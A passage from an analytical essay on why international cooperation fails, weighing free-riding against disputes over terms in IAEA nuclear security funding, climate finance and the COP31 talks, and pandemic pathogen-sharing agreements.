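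Donors are just as intent on controlling how their money is spent. In 2024 only 9 per cent of contributions were not tied to particular activities. The IAEA had a list of projects that members wanted but nobody would fund, and donors' conditions prevented it from using existing contributions for them. At the end of that year the Fund held €67 million, most of which the IAEA had to spend according to agreements with donors. The shortfall therefore stems partly from disagreement over what the money should be spent on.

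Some states also free-ride. Of the IAEA's roughly 180 members, 48 have ever given to the Fund and 25 gave between 2020 and 2024. Many of the others are too poor for their contributions to make a practical difference, so the richer non-donors matter more. Some G-77 members give despite the group's position. China, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates all contributed in 2024.

### Charging by benefit or by risk

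Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in 2009 that all states should pay more for the IAEA's safeguards, since all benefit from its work against the spread of nuclear weapons. Safeguards are inspections that check whether a government is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Sagan objected to a proposal to charge states in proportion to the facilities that the IAEA inspects, because the whole burden would fall on the states with those facilities.

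Burford (2012), in *A Nuclear-User-Pays Model of International Security*, replied that nuclear activities expose everyone to risk but provide electricity or weapons only to the few states that undertake them. On this view, charging a country without nuclear activities makes it pay for protection against other countries' choices. Burford did not object to voluntary gifts from such countries. New Zealand, which has no reactors, gave to the Fund in 2024.

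Burford proposed to calculate each state's share of the costs in five steps.

1. A board of experts from nuclear and non-nuclear states, probably under the United Nations, lists every state's civilian and military nuclear activities, along with its nuclear-capable missiles and its advanced industries that could serve a weapons programme.
2. For each activity, the board estimates how severe an accident, theft or attack would be.
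3. It estimates the probability of that event, taking account of existing safeguards such as guards and border controls.
4. It multiplies severity by probability and adds up the results for each state.
5. It divides each state's total by the world total. The result is the state's "national nuclear risk factor", its share of the bill.

A country would not pay merely because smugglers might use its weak borders. Burford reasoned that smugglers would have no nuclear material to carry if other countries had not produced it. He also allowed for developing countries to receive discounts like those in the UN budget.

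Suppose there are three states and the board makes these estimates:

| State and activity | Severity | Yearly probability | Risk | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large nuclear arsenal | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.0 | 67% |
| B, a poorly guarded research reactor | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 17% |
| C, several power stations | 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 17% |

If the board instead puts the chance of disaster with A's arsenal at 0.02 per cent, A's share falls from two thirds to one sixth, and B and C each pay 42 per cent. These shares depend on a probability that nobody can observe. Engineers can estimate how often a cooling pump fails because pumps have failed many times, but no failure of nuclear deterrence has yet led to nuclear war. Burford cited the engineer Martin Hellman, who thought analysts could estimate the chance of such a war by combining the chances of smaller failures that might lead to it. Joseph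 Nye, a scholar of international relations and former US defence official, had criticised such calculations for treating the chances as constant and the events as independent.

Burford expected disputes over the estimates but argued that a nuclear war would be so severe that even a low probability would give arsenals a very high risk factor. This holds only if the probability is not low enough to offset the severity. Nuclear-armed governments would also say that their weapons prevent wars and ask for a deduction. The choice of experts would then become another dispute over terms, because every government would want people on the board whose estimates suited it.

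The scheme would reward better guarding. If B halved its chance of theft, its share of the bill would fall from 17 to 9 per cent. With a bill the size of the Fund in 2024, B would save about €2 million a year, which may be less than the better guarding would cost. Burford had a much larger bill in mind, including the cost of dismantling arsenals. A larger bill would strengthen the incentive, but it would also give the states with the most to pay a stronger reason to stay out.

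Nuclear-armed states would probably refuse. Burford thought they already paid for most of the work. If the board found they were paying too much, he argued, they would have good evidence for asking other nuclear states to pay more, but those other states would still have to agree. If it found they were paying too little, they could keep the present system, which lets them choose how much to pay and for what. If they took part, they would also have to accept outsiders' estimates of how well they guard their weapons. Burford left the question of how to enforce payment for later.

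He did have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states with chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and for having inspectors verify the work. But those states had already agreed to give up their weapons, while nuclear-armed states would be paying for risks they intend to keep creating. Sagan's principle is easier to accept because it requires less of them, but it doesn't specify how much more each state should pay. The formula does, but it requires governments to agree on something harder.

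### Military stocks

The Convention and its Amendment do not cover material in military use. At the IAEA's 2024 nuclear security conference, South Africa's ambassador, Rapulane Molekane (2024), said that civilian highly enriched uranium was "only a tiny fraction" of existing stocks, and that any meaningful discussion also had to cover military material. Nuclear-armed governments have kept their military stocks outside the treaty, and the conference's two presidents likewise limited their call for less highly enriched uranium to "civilian stocks".

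Molekane describes the imbalance accurately, but South Africa has its own stake in the issue. It still has highly enriched uranium from the bombs it dismantled around 1990 and has resisted American requests to give up the material. Offering South Africa some assurance about military stocks in return for its uranium would be one way to find out how much the complaint matters.

Secrecy explains much of the nuclear-armed states' position. Details of how they guard their warheads would help thieves and rival armed forces. But secrecy cannot justify leaving the stocks out of the treaty altogether, since governments could accept a general duty to guard them and still withhold the details. They already have such a duty under Resolution 1540, which involves no inspections. Inspections would let other governments judge their military sites, and no plausible payment seems likely to persuade them to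 accept that. On inspections, at least, the dispute looks more like a Deadlock than a distributive conflict.

### Access to nuclear energy

Developing countries also worry that stricter security rules will become a condition for buying reactors. The G-77 (2026) told the IAEA's Board that security should not hamper peaceful nuclear cooperation, and that the rules for small modular reactors, a new type that several countries hope to buy, should not become preconditions. Molekane took the same position. Iran has claimed that the right to peaceful nuclear technology includes enrichment and reprocessing, which can also produce material for bombs. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had already addressed this worry about access in the agency's *Securing Our Future* (2024): "Nuclear security is not a hindrance to technology access, it is an enabler."

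Both views can be right. A theft or an act of sabotage would set back nuclear power everywhere, so good security protects the whole industry, but the buyer still has to pay for it. Exporters could require buyers to prove that their security is good before selling them anything. According to NTI (2025), disagreements between the United States and Russia have blocked further progress on this idea in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where exporters discuss common rules for sales. Even if relations between the two governments improved, exporters would still have a reason to defect from such a rule, since the one that demands less security may win the contract.

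In a narrower dispute, developing countries got their way. IAEA staff had written of a "holistic or integrated approach" to safety, security and safeguards, and the G-77 objected to treating the three together. Safeguards are legally binding inspections, whereas each government decides for itself how to guard its material. By 2026 the IAEA had stopped using the phrase in its safety and security reviews. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, whose members belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has likewise demanded a clear line between legal obligations and voluntary measures in safeguards. Both groups fear that voluntary steps will gradually become compulsory, a concern about sovereignty more than money.

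### Disarmament

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up the option of nuclear weapons, and the five allowed to keep them promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many governments without weapons think the five have broken that promise. Jayantha Dhanapala, a former UN under-secretary-general for disarmament, made a similar complaint in his reply to Sagan: "An inherently discriminatory treaty cannot be strengthened by further discrimination." In 2025 the 121-member Non-Aligned Movement called for renewed efforts to end the "impasse" in disarmament. Molekane said that a decade of conference declarations had reaffirmed the goal without tangible progress, and that nuclear security could not be complete while the weapons existed.

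The funding states usually respond on disarmament with general wording or do not mention it. EU diplomats left it out of their 2026 statement on nuclear security. Scoop's *Radioactive material 'a magnet for malicious intent'* reports that ministers at the IAEA's 2020 conference reaffirmed disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses together. Everyone could sign this wording because it required nothing new of the nuclear-armed states. Governments failed to agree when they had to set actual priorities for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) reports that the president of that year's review conference gave up after four drafts.

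Resentment over disarmament is sincere and old, and it makes new obligations harder to negotiate, but there is little evidence that it makes governments guard particular sites badly. South Africa joined the Amendment in 2024, the same year Molekane complained. Burford thought a sense of injustice had weakened support for Resolution 1540, but he also noted that many developing countries lack the means to carry it out. A government without trained inspectors would fall short even if the nuclear-armed states disarmed.

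### The missing declaration of 2024

Every participating government accepted the declarations from the IAEA's ministerial conferences on nuclear security in 2013, 2016 and 2020. The fourth conference, held in Vienna from 20 to 24 May 2024, ended without an agreed declaration. The IAEA's *Co-Presidents’ Report* (2024) records that many members agreed with the draft but that there was no consensus. The conference's presidents, from Australia and Kazakhstan, instead issued a joint statement and asked governments to support it.

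*States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* (Davenport, 2024) reported that Iran had blocked the declaration. According to Roth, who relied on diplomats involved in the talks, Iran objected to wording that promoted gender diversity, while every other government was ready to accept the text. Similar wording first appeared in the 2020 declaration, so either Iran's position had changed or the objection served another purpose.

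None of the four long-running disputes seems to have caused the failure. Molekane supported gender equality in the IAEA's security work, and the G-77 has endorsed gender balance at the agency. Free-riding was not the cause either, since the declaration would not have committed anyone to a particular expense. Iran lost very little by blocking a text without legal force, so even a mild dislike of one passage was enough reason to block it. The other governments also lost little by keeping the passage, because most could endorse the joint statement anyway. Roth thought the presidents had decided that a more ambitious text was worth losing consensus. If so, neither side wanted agreement enough to give way on a few words.

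Low priority better explains the conference's modest results. By Roth's count, 53 ministers attended in 2020. In 2024 the IAEA counted 17 ministers and 21 vice-ministers, so ministerial attendance fell even if the earlier figure included deputies. For the first time in at least a decade, the United States did not send a cabinet member. Governments announced only a handful of new joint initiatives, and the joint statement, as in the past, asked for reductions in highly enriched uranium but not in plutonium.

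### Since the conference

The IAEA intended to submit a new four-year nuclear security plan to its Board in September 2025. In March 2026 the G-77 still described the plan as "upcoming" and noted that the agency was continuing to work under the 2022–2025 plan. The G-77 wanted the new plan to keep funding voluntary and security separate from safeguards. The dispute over these terms may have contributed to the delay, but the delay alone does not prove that it did. Also in March 2026, the European Union warned of a significant shortfall in some security programmes.

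War has taken up much of the IAEA's attention. Russia has occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine since 2022. In September 2025 members adopted a resolution about the station, while Iran, Russia and China withdrew a draft of their own under American pressure, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. In March 2026 the Board voted 20 to 4, with 10 abstentions, to pass a resolution on attacks against Ukraine's energy system, according to *The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution* (2026) by Energoatom, the Ukrainian company that runs the country's reactors.

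Iran has divided the Board in a similar way. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026) reported that members voted 21 to 3 in June 2026, with 10 abstentions, to tell Iran to account fully for its enriched uranium. In a statement that month, the head of the IAEA (2026) described a drone strike on 17 May that damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah power station in the United Arab Emirates. The Convention was written to address theft and sabotage, and leaves the conduct of armed forces in war to other law. Better terms on payment or guarding would not have stopped these attacks.

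Governments began to lose interest in preventing nuclear theft years before the war in Ukraine, though the war made the decline harder to reverse. The last summit took place in 2016, after American and Russian cooperation had broken down, and pledges became fewer. NTI's Nuclear Security Index, which has scored countries since 2012, showed momentum fading by 2020. The pandemic then halted the IAEA's expert reviews. By 2023, Roth noted, half of the countries with weapons-usable material had gone backwards on measures that give other countries confidence in their nuclear security.

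Some routine work has continued. The IAEA completed five reviews of physical protection in the year to June 2025 and was revising its main recommendations, which date from 2011. Parties to the Amendment are to meet again in Vienna in April 2027.

### Removing the uranium

Governments have had much more success getting rid of material. Holgate, in *Cooperative Risk Management and Reduction*, wrote that more than 50 countries had weapons-usable material in 1991 and that 22 still had it thirty years later. The United States and Russia together eliminated almost 800 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. These reductions are probably the best evidence that governments can agree on terms in this field, because a country that has given up all its material no longer has to guard it.

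Several features made the terms easier to settle. The United States or the Soviet Union had supplied much of the civilian uranium as fuel for research reactors, and one or two governments could pay to take it back without waiting for a worldwide agreement. They could also supply low-enriched fuel, which is unsuitable for a bomb, so the host kept its reactor and had less reason to fear for its nuclear research. Inspectors did not need access to military sites. Once the uranium had left, the host could not easily reverse the deal, whereas a promise to guard it well would have needed checking every year.

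Ukraine's agreement shows how such a bargain could work. At the 2010 summit, its government promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium within two years, and the United States promised replacement fuel and a new research facility. The last shipment left in March 2012, just before the next summit, which gave both governments a deadline and their leaders a chance to take credit.

Belarus made a similar promise in December 2010 but suspended it in 2011 after the United States imposed sanctions over the Belarusian government's treatment of the opposition. The issue was leverage in that dispute rather than guarding or payment, and the uranium gave Belarus leverage only while Belarus still had it.

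The easier cases also came first. Of the 22 countries that remained, Holgate wrote, nine had nuclear weapons programmes and most of the others faced serious technical or political obstacles to removal. Progress has slowed as a result. A US official told the 2024 conference that the United States had helped to dispose of 160 kilograms of foreign material since 2020, Davenport reported. Offers to remove unwanted reactor fuel also do little for governments that want more material. Holgate listed eight countries that were increasing production for civilian or military use: France, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

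## Climate and pandemic agreements as tests of the two explanations

Explanations of failed cooperation are easier to test in climate and pandemic policy than in nuclear security, where secrecy means outsiders seldom learn what a government refused or why. Researchers can compare carbon prices and climate laws across countries, and they can read draft treaties to see which terms negotiators still dispute.

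### What each explanation predicts

If free-riding is the main obstacle, we would expect governments to act only when others do, and to do little without a treaty that assures them others will act. We would also expect them to want strong monitoring and penalties, since each would contribute more if it could be sure that the others would too.

If the main obstacle is disagreement over terms, governments should divide over who pays, who cuts emissions and who gets vaccines. Each government's position should reflect what it expects to gain or lose, and a better offer should win over a holdout even if enforcement stays weak.

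Climate researchers also use "distributive conflict" for struggles inside a country. Closing coal mines hurts miners and mine owners, while companies that build wind farms gain, so national policy may depend on which side wins. This differs from a dispute between governments that all prefer some agreement to none, because a mine owner may prefer no climate policy to any on offer. Evidence that coal companies block climate laws is therefore of little use in judging whether governments could agree on how to share the burden.

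### Did governments wait for each other?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) examined statistics, archives and interviews with elites, and found little support for the free-riding account of climate politics. Governments had adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and of whether a treaty discouraged free-riding. Aklin and Mildenberger thought conflict between winners and losers within each country could explain this pattern.

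Many well-known climate cases fit the distributive conflict explanation. Finland taxed carbon in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before governments had signed any climate treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission targets, but the European Union still opened its carbon market in 2005. Australia began charging companies for their emissions in 2012 and stopped in 2014, after voters elected a government that opposed the charge. The election explains that reversal much better than anything other countries did in those two years.

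Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of free-riding do not predict that governments will copy each other or do nothing without a treaty. If so, evidence that governments do not copy each other, and that they act without a treaty, does not count against those models.

For example, suppose countries A and B each gain 2 from every unit of emissions cut, whichever country cuts it. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Acting alone, each country stops at 2 units, because cutting further would cost it more than the 2 per unit it gains. Each ends with a net benefit of 6. If both cut 4 units, each would end with 8. But if A cuts 4, B can cut only 2 and end with 10.

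Both governments in this example act without a treaty. If B stopped cutting, A would still cut 2 units, because its own benefit from them would be the same. An observer would see unilateral action and no reciprocity, but each country makes only half the cuts that would be best for both, and the Prisoner's Dilemma applies to the half they don't make.

The example can also include domestic conflict. Suppose an election in A brings in a party backed by wind companies, which values each unit of cuts at 3 instead of 2. A now cuts 3 units, but the best level for both countries together has risen to 5, because each unit is still worth 2 to B and A ignores that benefit. Domestic politics can explain why a country's policy changes, while free-riding explains why the policy still falls short of what would be best for everyone.

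The European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020 whatever others did, and to 30 per cent below if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the higher target, but its emissions fell by about 30 per cent anyway, partly because of the pandemic.

Aklin and Mildenberger answered their critics in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Kennard and Schnakenberg are right that unilateral climate laws cannot logically rule out free-riding, but evidence that is merely consistent with a theory does not support it. Aklin and Mildenberger had already observed in 2020 that free-riding and domestic conflict often lead to the same behaviour, which is a problem for both explanations.

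### Better tests of free-riding

If governments free-ride, larger countries should do more than small ones, all else equal, because they keep more of the benefit of their own emission cuts. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* by checking whether countries with a larger share of the world's population had higher carbon prices. They used average carbon prices for 2020, weighted by the emissions each price covered. After they controlled for other likely influences, the data did not support the prediction.

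Sweden is an extreme case. In 2020 its carbon tax was more than $100 a tonne, though it had only about 0.13 per cent of the world's people. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, spread evenly over everyone alive, Swedes together bear about 13 cents of it. A government that cared only about climate damage to its own citizens would not have chosen that tax. Sweden's government may have wanted the revenue or cleaner air, or have cared about people elsewhere.

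In *Collective action in an asymmetric world*, Chen and Zeckhauser (2018) studied the pledges that countries submitted before the 2015 Paris climate conference. They found that larger countries pledged more in proportion to their income and past emissions, while countries with a small interest in the outcome tended to "ride cheaply", contributing something but less than their share. Zeckhauser had helped find the same pattern in NATO's defence spending half a century earlier.

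One study measured pledges, which cost nothing when a government makes them, and the other measured carbon prices, which people are already paying. But carbon prices leave out much of what governments do about climate change. In 2020, for example, the United States relied mainly on regulations and tax credits. The carbon-price evidence makes it doubtful that free-riding explains most of the variation between countries, but it doesn't show how much countries would do altogether if each took into account the benefits to the others.

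Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested whether countries do less when others do more. Many free-riding models assume they do, because each further emissions cut is worth less once others have made large ones. Melnick compared the number of climate laws each country passed in each year from 1990 to 2024 with the number all other countries had passed the year before. When the number elsewhere doubled, a country's chance of passing a law the next year was about 19 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of about 34 per cent. Countries' environmental policies also grew stricter together.

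Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other. When one country adopts a strict policy, others take it as a sign that green industries will be profitable, and this can outweigh the temptation to leave the work to the first country. He calls his results correlations, and he is right to be cautious, because in any year the number of laws passed by all other countries is almost the same for every country. This makes it hard for his method to separate learning from anything that influenced all governments at once, such as a fall in the price of solar panels.

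Voters do not seem to respond to conditional promises either. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger's *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. People became more supportive of ambitious policy at home when a foreign government promised to act unconditionally, but not when it promised to act only if others did. This counts against the idea that the public demands reciprocity, though governments may bargain in ways that voters never see.

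### Why Paris has no penalties

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a rich country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period and cut a further 30 per cent of that amount as a penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. The decision to leave out penalties is hard to explain if governments feared free-riding above all.

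Hale (2018) argued in *Catalytic cooperation* that the usual free-rider model misdescribes the climate problem. Some countries want to cut emissions for their own reasons, and their early efforts make it cheaper for others to follow. A treaty can therefore start with willing governments, before it is able to punish cheats, and encourage the rest to raise their targets over time.

Downs and colleagues' work on compliance suggests a less hopeful reading, that governments may have dropped penalties because they had stopped asking for commitments that needed them. Canada's record supports this reading. Its emissions were far above its Kyoto target when it announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, so it never faced the penalty. Governments do sometimes accept stronger measures, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

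The European Union has also acted alone against countries with low carbon prices. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and some other goods have had to pay for the emissions from producing them. Europeans defend the charge as protection against free-riding, while exporters such as India call it a trade barrier that makes poorer countries pay. A measure meant to solve an enforcement problem can therefore cause a dispute over terms.

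### Who pays for climate policy abroad

The clearest distributive disputes between governments are about climate finance, the money rich countries provide to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to a hotter climate. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, calculates that they first reached that level in 2022. In 2024 governments agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries in the lead, as part of a broader goal of $1.3 trillion from all sources. One assessment, cited in allAfrica's *COP31*, suggests that the annual total could fall $840 billion short of the broader goal on current trends.

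Governments have not divided either goal into national shares. If the total falls short, no rich country has clearly broken its own promise, and each has a reason to let the others make up the difference. Rich countries would also like China and the wealthy Gulf states to pay, but the list of countries required to pay dates from 1992, when those states were poorer. The dispute over shares makes free-riding easier because nobody can enforce a share that governments have not agreed on.

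The bargaining also depends on what the money buys. If a donor pays another country to close a coal plant, the donor's own climate benefits, much as the United States became safer when Russia guarded its plutonium. If the donor pays for a sea wall in Bangladesh, nearly all the benefit stays in Bangladesh. A donor that cares only about its own citizens would gain from the sea wall only if it got something in return, such as emission cuts. Without such an exchange, a dispute over adaptation money is close to a Deadlock. In practice, donors do pay something, because they also act from a sense of responsibility or to keep good relations.

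Governments disagreed over both kinds of money at the latest UN climate conference, COP31, which ended in Antalya, Türkiye, on 22 November 2026 without a general political agreement. The year before, they had called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035 but had not specified the starting point. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that they again failed to agree on one, and that the African countries' representative criticised the draft agreement for leaving it out.

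The choice of starting point changes the tripled total by about $42 billion a year. The UN Environment Programme counted about $26 billion of public adaptation finance for developing countries in 2023, which would triple to $78 billion a year. Rich countries had earlier promised about $40 billion by 2025, which would triple to $120 billion. Even perfect monitoring would not help until governments chose between such figures, because auditors would not know which total to check against.

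They also argued over what to discuss in future. Developing countries wanted a two-year programme on Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, which obliges rich countries to provide finance. The European Union and other rich countries resisted, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank whose account appears in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that the conference did approve a programme for 2027 and 2028 that covers these obligations, but the think tank called the result largely procedural. Rich countries can easily accept an obligation to "provide finance" while nobody has set an amount for each country.

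Actual payments remain small. Donors pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which aims to raise at least $1.2 billion between 2026 and 2029, or $300 million a year. A separate fund for damage that countries can no longer avoid has received requests for about $2.8 billion from 119 developing countries. These shortfalls are consistent with free-riding among donors, but they could also reflect donors' preference for paying through channels they control, since most of the 17 members of the Adaptation Fund's new board will come from developing countries.

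The general agreement, which the hosts called the Antalya Pact, failed mainly over fossil fuels. The last draft left out the move away from them that governments had agreed on in 2023. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to accept the omission. According to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, the EU preferred no agreement to a weak one. The pact would have imposed few firm duties, so the EU gave up little by refusing it.

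Panama and the Marshall Islands are developing countries, so the split was not simply between donors and recipients. Officials from the Turkish presidency gave another explanation, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a mention of fossil fuels based on earlier decisions and that the EU had then objected to wording on trade. The presidency had its own reputation to protect, and the Indian think tank has long argued for developing countries' claims, so neither is neutral. If the Turkish officials are right, a compromise on fossil fuels was available and the last dispute was over what to concede in return. Either way, because the pact combined finance and fossil fuels in one package, its provisions on adaptation money failed with the rest.

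### Indonesia withholds its flu samples

A pandemic agreement has to cover both virus samples and vaccines, which different countries control. The country where a new virus appears has the first samples, which other countries need to track the virus and make vaccines. Most vaccine factories are in a small number of mainly rich or large countries, which may keep the first doses for themselves.

Since 1952, laboratories had sent flu samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO) without asking for anything specific in return. By early 2007, more people had died of H5N1 bird flu in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company had made a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given the network, and that Indonesia would have to buy it at a commercial price. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples and said Indonesia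 would resume only if it had fair access to vaccines.

Other governments accused Indonesia of endangering everyone, itself included, by withholding samples of a virus that might start a pandemic. Indonesia had defected in the sense that it broke with a long-standing practice of sharing such samples. But it gained nothing by leaving others to collect them, because nobody else had them. Withholding them was useful only as a way to get better terms. Indonesia also had more bargaining power than most poor countries, since it had many cases of a virus that vaccine makers badly wanted to study.

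Supari's motives were mixed. Her ministry negotiated with an American drug company while it was refusing samples to the WHO, and she later suggested that the United States might use viruses to make biological weapons. No vaccine deal would have removed that suspicion. Still, Indonesia stated what it wanted in return for samples and eventually supported a system that partly provided it. This is good evidence that access to vaccines was a large part of the dispute.

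The WHO's members spent four years negotiating the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which they adopted in May 2011. Countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. Companies that receive them must sign a contract with the WHO, in which vaccine makers choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating a share of their pandemic vaccine, usually at least 10 per cent, or reserving a similar share at an affordable price. Companies that use the WHO's flu surveillance network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, which was half of what the network cost to run in 2011.

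The contracts reduce the need to trust companies, because the companies sign before they receive a sample. But no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so no company has yet had to deliver the vaccine. A government under pressure to protect its own people could still stop exports from factories on its territory, whatever the companies had promised.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

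The framework did not apply to Covid-19, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant, and other governments responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. Many developing countries concluded that they would again share information promptly and then have to wait for the benefits.

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks. It extends the practice of sharing pathogen samples in return for medical products to other dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to aim to make 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as it produces them. It must donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices.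 If the participating companies made 5 billion doses of vaccine, the WHO would receive at least 500 million free and could buy up to another 500 million.

An earlier draft had made 20 per cent a minimum, but negotiators compromised on a target. They left the details of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries must adopt the annex before they can sign or ratify the agreement, which takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it.

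| | Influenza framework (2011) | Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pathogens** | Flu viruses that could cause a pandemic | Any pathogen that could; exact definition in dispute |
| **Genetic sequences** | No settled rules | Included, but terms of access in dispute |
| **Products in a pandemic** | Companies choose from a list; usually 10% donated or reserved | Target of 20%, at least half of it donated |
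| **Current state** | In use | Waiting for the annex |

Genetic sequences cause much of the difficulty, because a company that can download a virus's genetic code no longer needs a physical sample to start work on a vaccine. In January 2020, Moderna chose the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the sequence. A country that supplies a sequence loses most of its bargaining power once the sequence is public, because it cannot take the information back.

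Developing countries therefore want companies and other users to identify themselves and accept binding contracts with the WHO, while many rich countries favour anonymous access. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports this split after the seventh round of talks, in July 2026, and agrees with developing countries that anonymity would make it impossible to share benefits effectively.

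The enforcement argument against anonymous access to sequence data is strong. Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million from a vaccine and would have to give away doses worth $100 million. Before it has the sequence, it would gladly sign a contract to give the doses in return for access. Once it has the sequence, it is $100 million better off if it gives nothing, and the WHO cannot hold an anonymous user to a contract. Governments that say they support sharing benefits should be able to explain how they would enforce it without knowing who used the data.

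Rich countries and many scientists answer that registration and contracts could slow research when a few days' delay matters. This concern is reasonable, but registration alone is probably not a serious obstacle. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the most widely used database of coronavirus sequences, GISAID, required users to identify themselves, and research still moved quickly. Contracts that oblige users to give up products or money are a heavier burden, and could lead some companies to look for sequences elsewhere.

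The United States could free-ride on the arrangement. It left the WHO in January 2026 and took no part in adopting the agreement, but American companies could still use any sequences in open databases. These companies could sign contracts voluntarily, but any that did would take on costs that their American rivals could avoid. The US government has also been asking African governments for samples as part of bilateral health-aid deals. If rich countries can get samples that way, they lose less from failed talks at the WHO, and developing countries lose some of their bargaining power.

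The annex is still unfinished. Members had planned to adopt it at their annual assembly in May 2026, but negotiators asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. In September they discussed which pathogens to include, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should oversee the system. One open question was whether to leave out influenza, which has its own rules. Ramakrishnan (2026), who writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands, reported progress but no consensus in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. Some delegates told him the stakes were too high to rush.

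Also in September, one of the agreement's original negotiators gave the opposite advice in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Both views make sense in Fearon's model, since the rules may last for decades but nobody knows when the next pandemic will begin.

Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who had co-chaired the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text. Members said they still intended to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

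### Judging motives by behaviour

Governments choose their arguments partly for effect. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones in the same period. This sounds like a fear of free-riding, but it was also a demand about who had to cut emissions. One of the two main sponsors, Robert Byrd, represented West Virginia, a coal state whose mines would have suffered even if China had accepted the same limits. The same vote could thus express a fear of free-riding, a dispute between countries and a conflict within the United States.

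A government's response to a changed offer is better evidence of its motives than its speeches. The Indonesian case is the strongest here because Indonesia asked for a share of the benefits and supported a system that provided one. Climate finance has not yet provided such a test. Rich countries have not offered developing countries the sums they asked for, so we do not know whether developing countries would then accept stricter limits on their own emissions. In the pandemic talks, developing countries could offer quick access to sequences with simple registration and a fixed fee. If rich countries refused that too, concern about research delays would seem less likely to be their main reason.

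Fearon's selection effect applies here too, since fear of cheating may have kept countries from making more ambitious proposals. This is less of a problem for the pandemic talks than for most, because some of the proposed terms are themselves means of enforcement. Developing countries are fighting over contracts because they expect companies to take the sequences and give nothing back. They would not be satisfied with settling the percentages first and leaving enforcement for later, since a promise of 20 per cent of production is of little use to a country that doubts it will be kept.

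The influenza framework and the pandemic annex show that disputes over terms can last for years before anyone has a chance to cheat, but they don't show how often free-riding would have made the same agreements fail later. To find out, researchers would need to vary the temptation to cheat while holding the dispute over shares constant, which is possible in laboratory experiments but rarely in diplomacy.

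## Whether a greater shared danger makes agreement easier

It seems natural to expect governments to stop haggling once a danger is great enough. The argument has three steps:

1. A catastrophe would hurt every government.
2. Every government would therefore rather accept any reasonable deal than have none.
3. Governments will therefore settle the terms quickly.

The worst pandemics and wars would harm every country, though some far more than others. But a government gains from paying to reduce a danger only if the danger is large compared with the cost of reducing it. If a government would have to pay 5 a year to remove a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing 100, it does better to accept the risk, because its expected loss is only 1 a year.

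The third step does not follow even when the first two are true. If A and B both prefer either of two deals to none, each knows that the other does too. The danger gives each side a reason to concede, but it also encourages each to hold out, because each has reason to expect that the other will give in rather than risk a catastrophe.

Fearon cites John Evans's account of the Kennedy Round trade talks, where far less was at stake than in a global catastrophe. Other governments thought the United States could not let the talks fail and expected it to make the final concessions. They probably gave up that hope only when the American administration did not ask Congress for more time.

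### How danger shortens the wait

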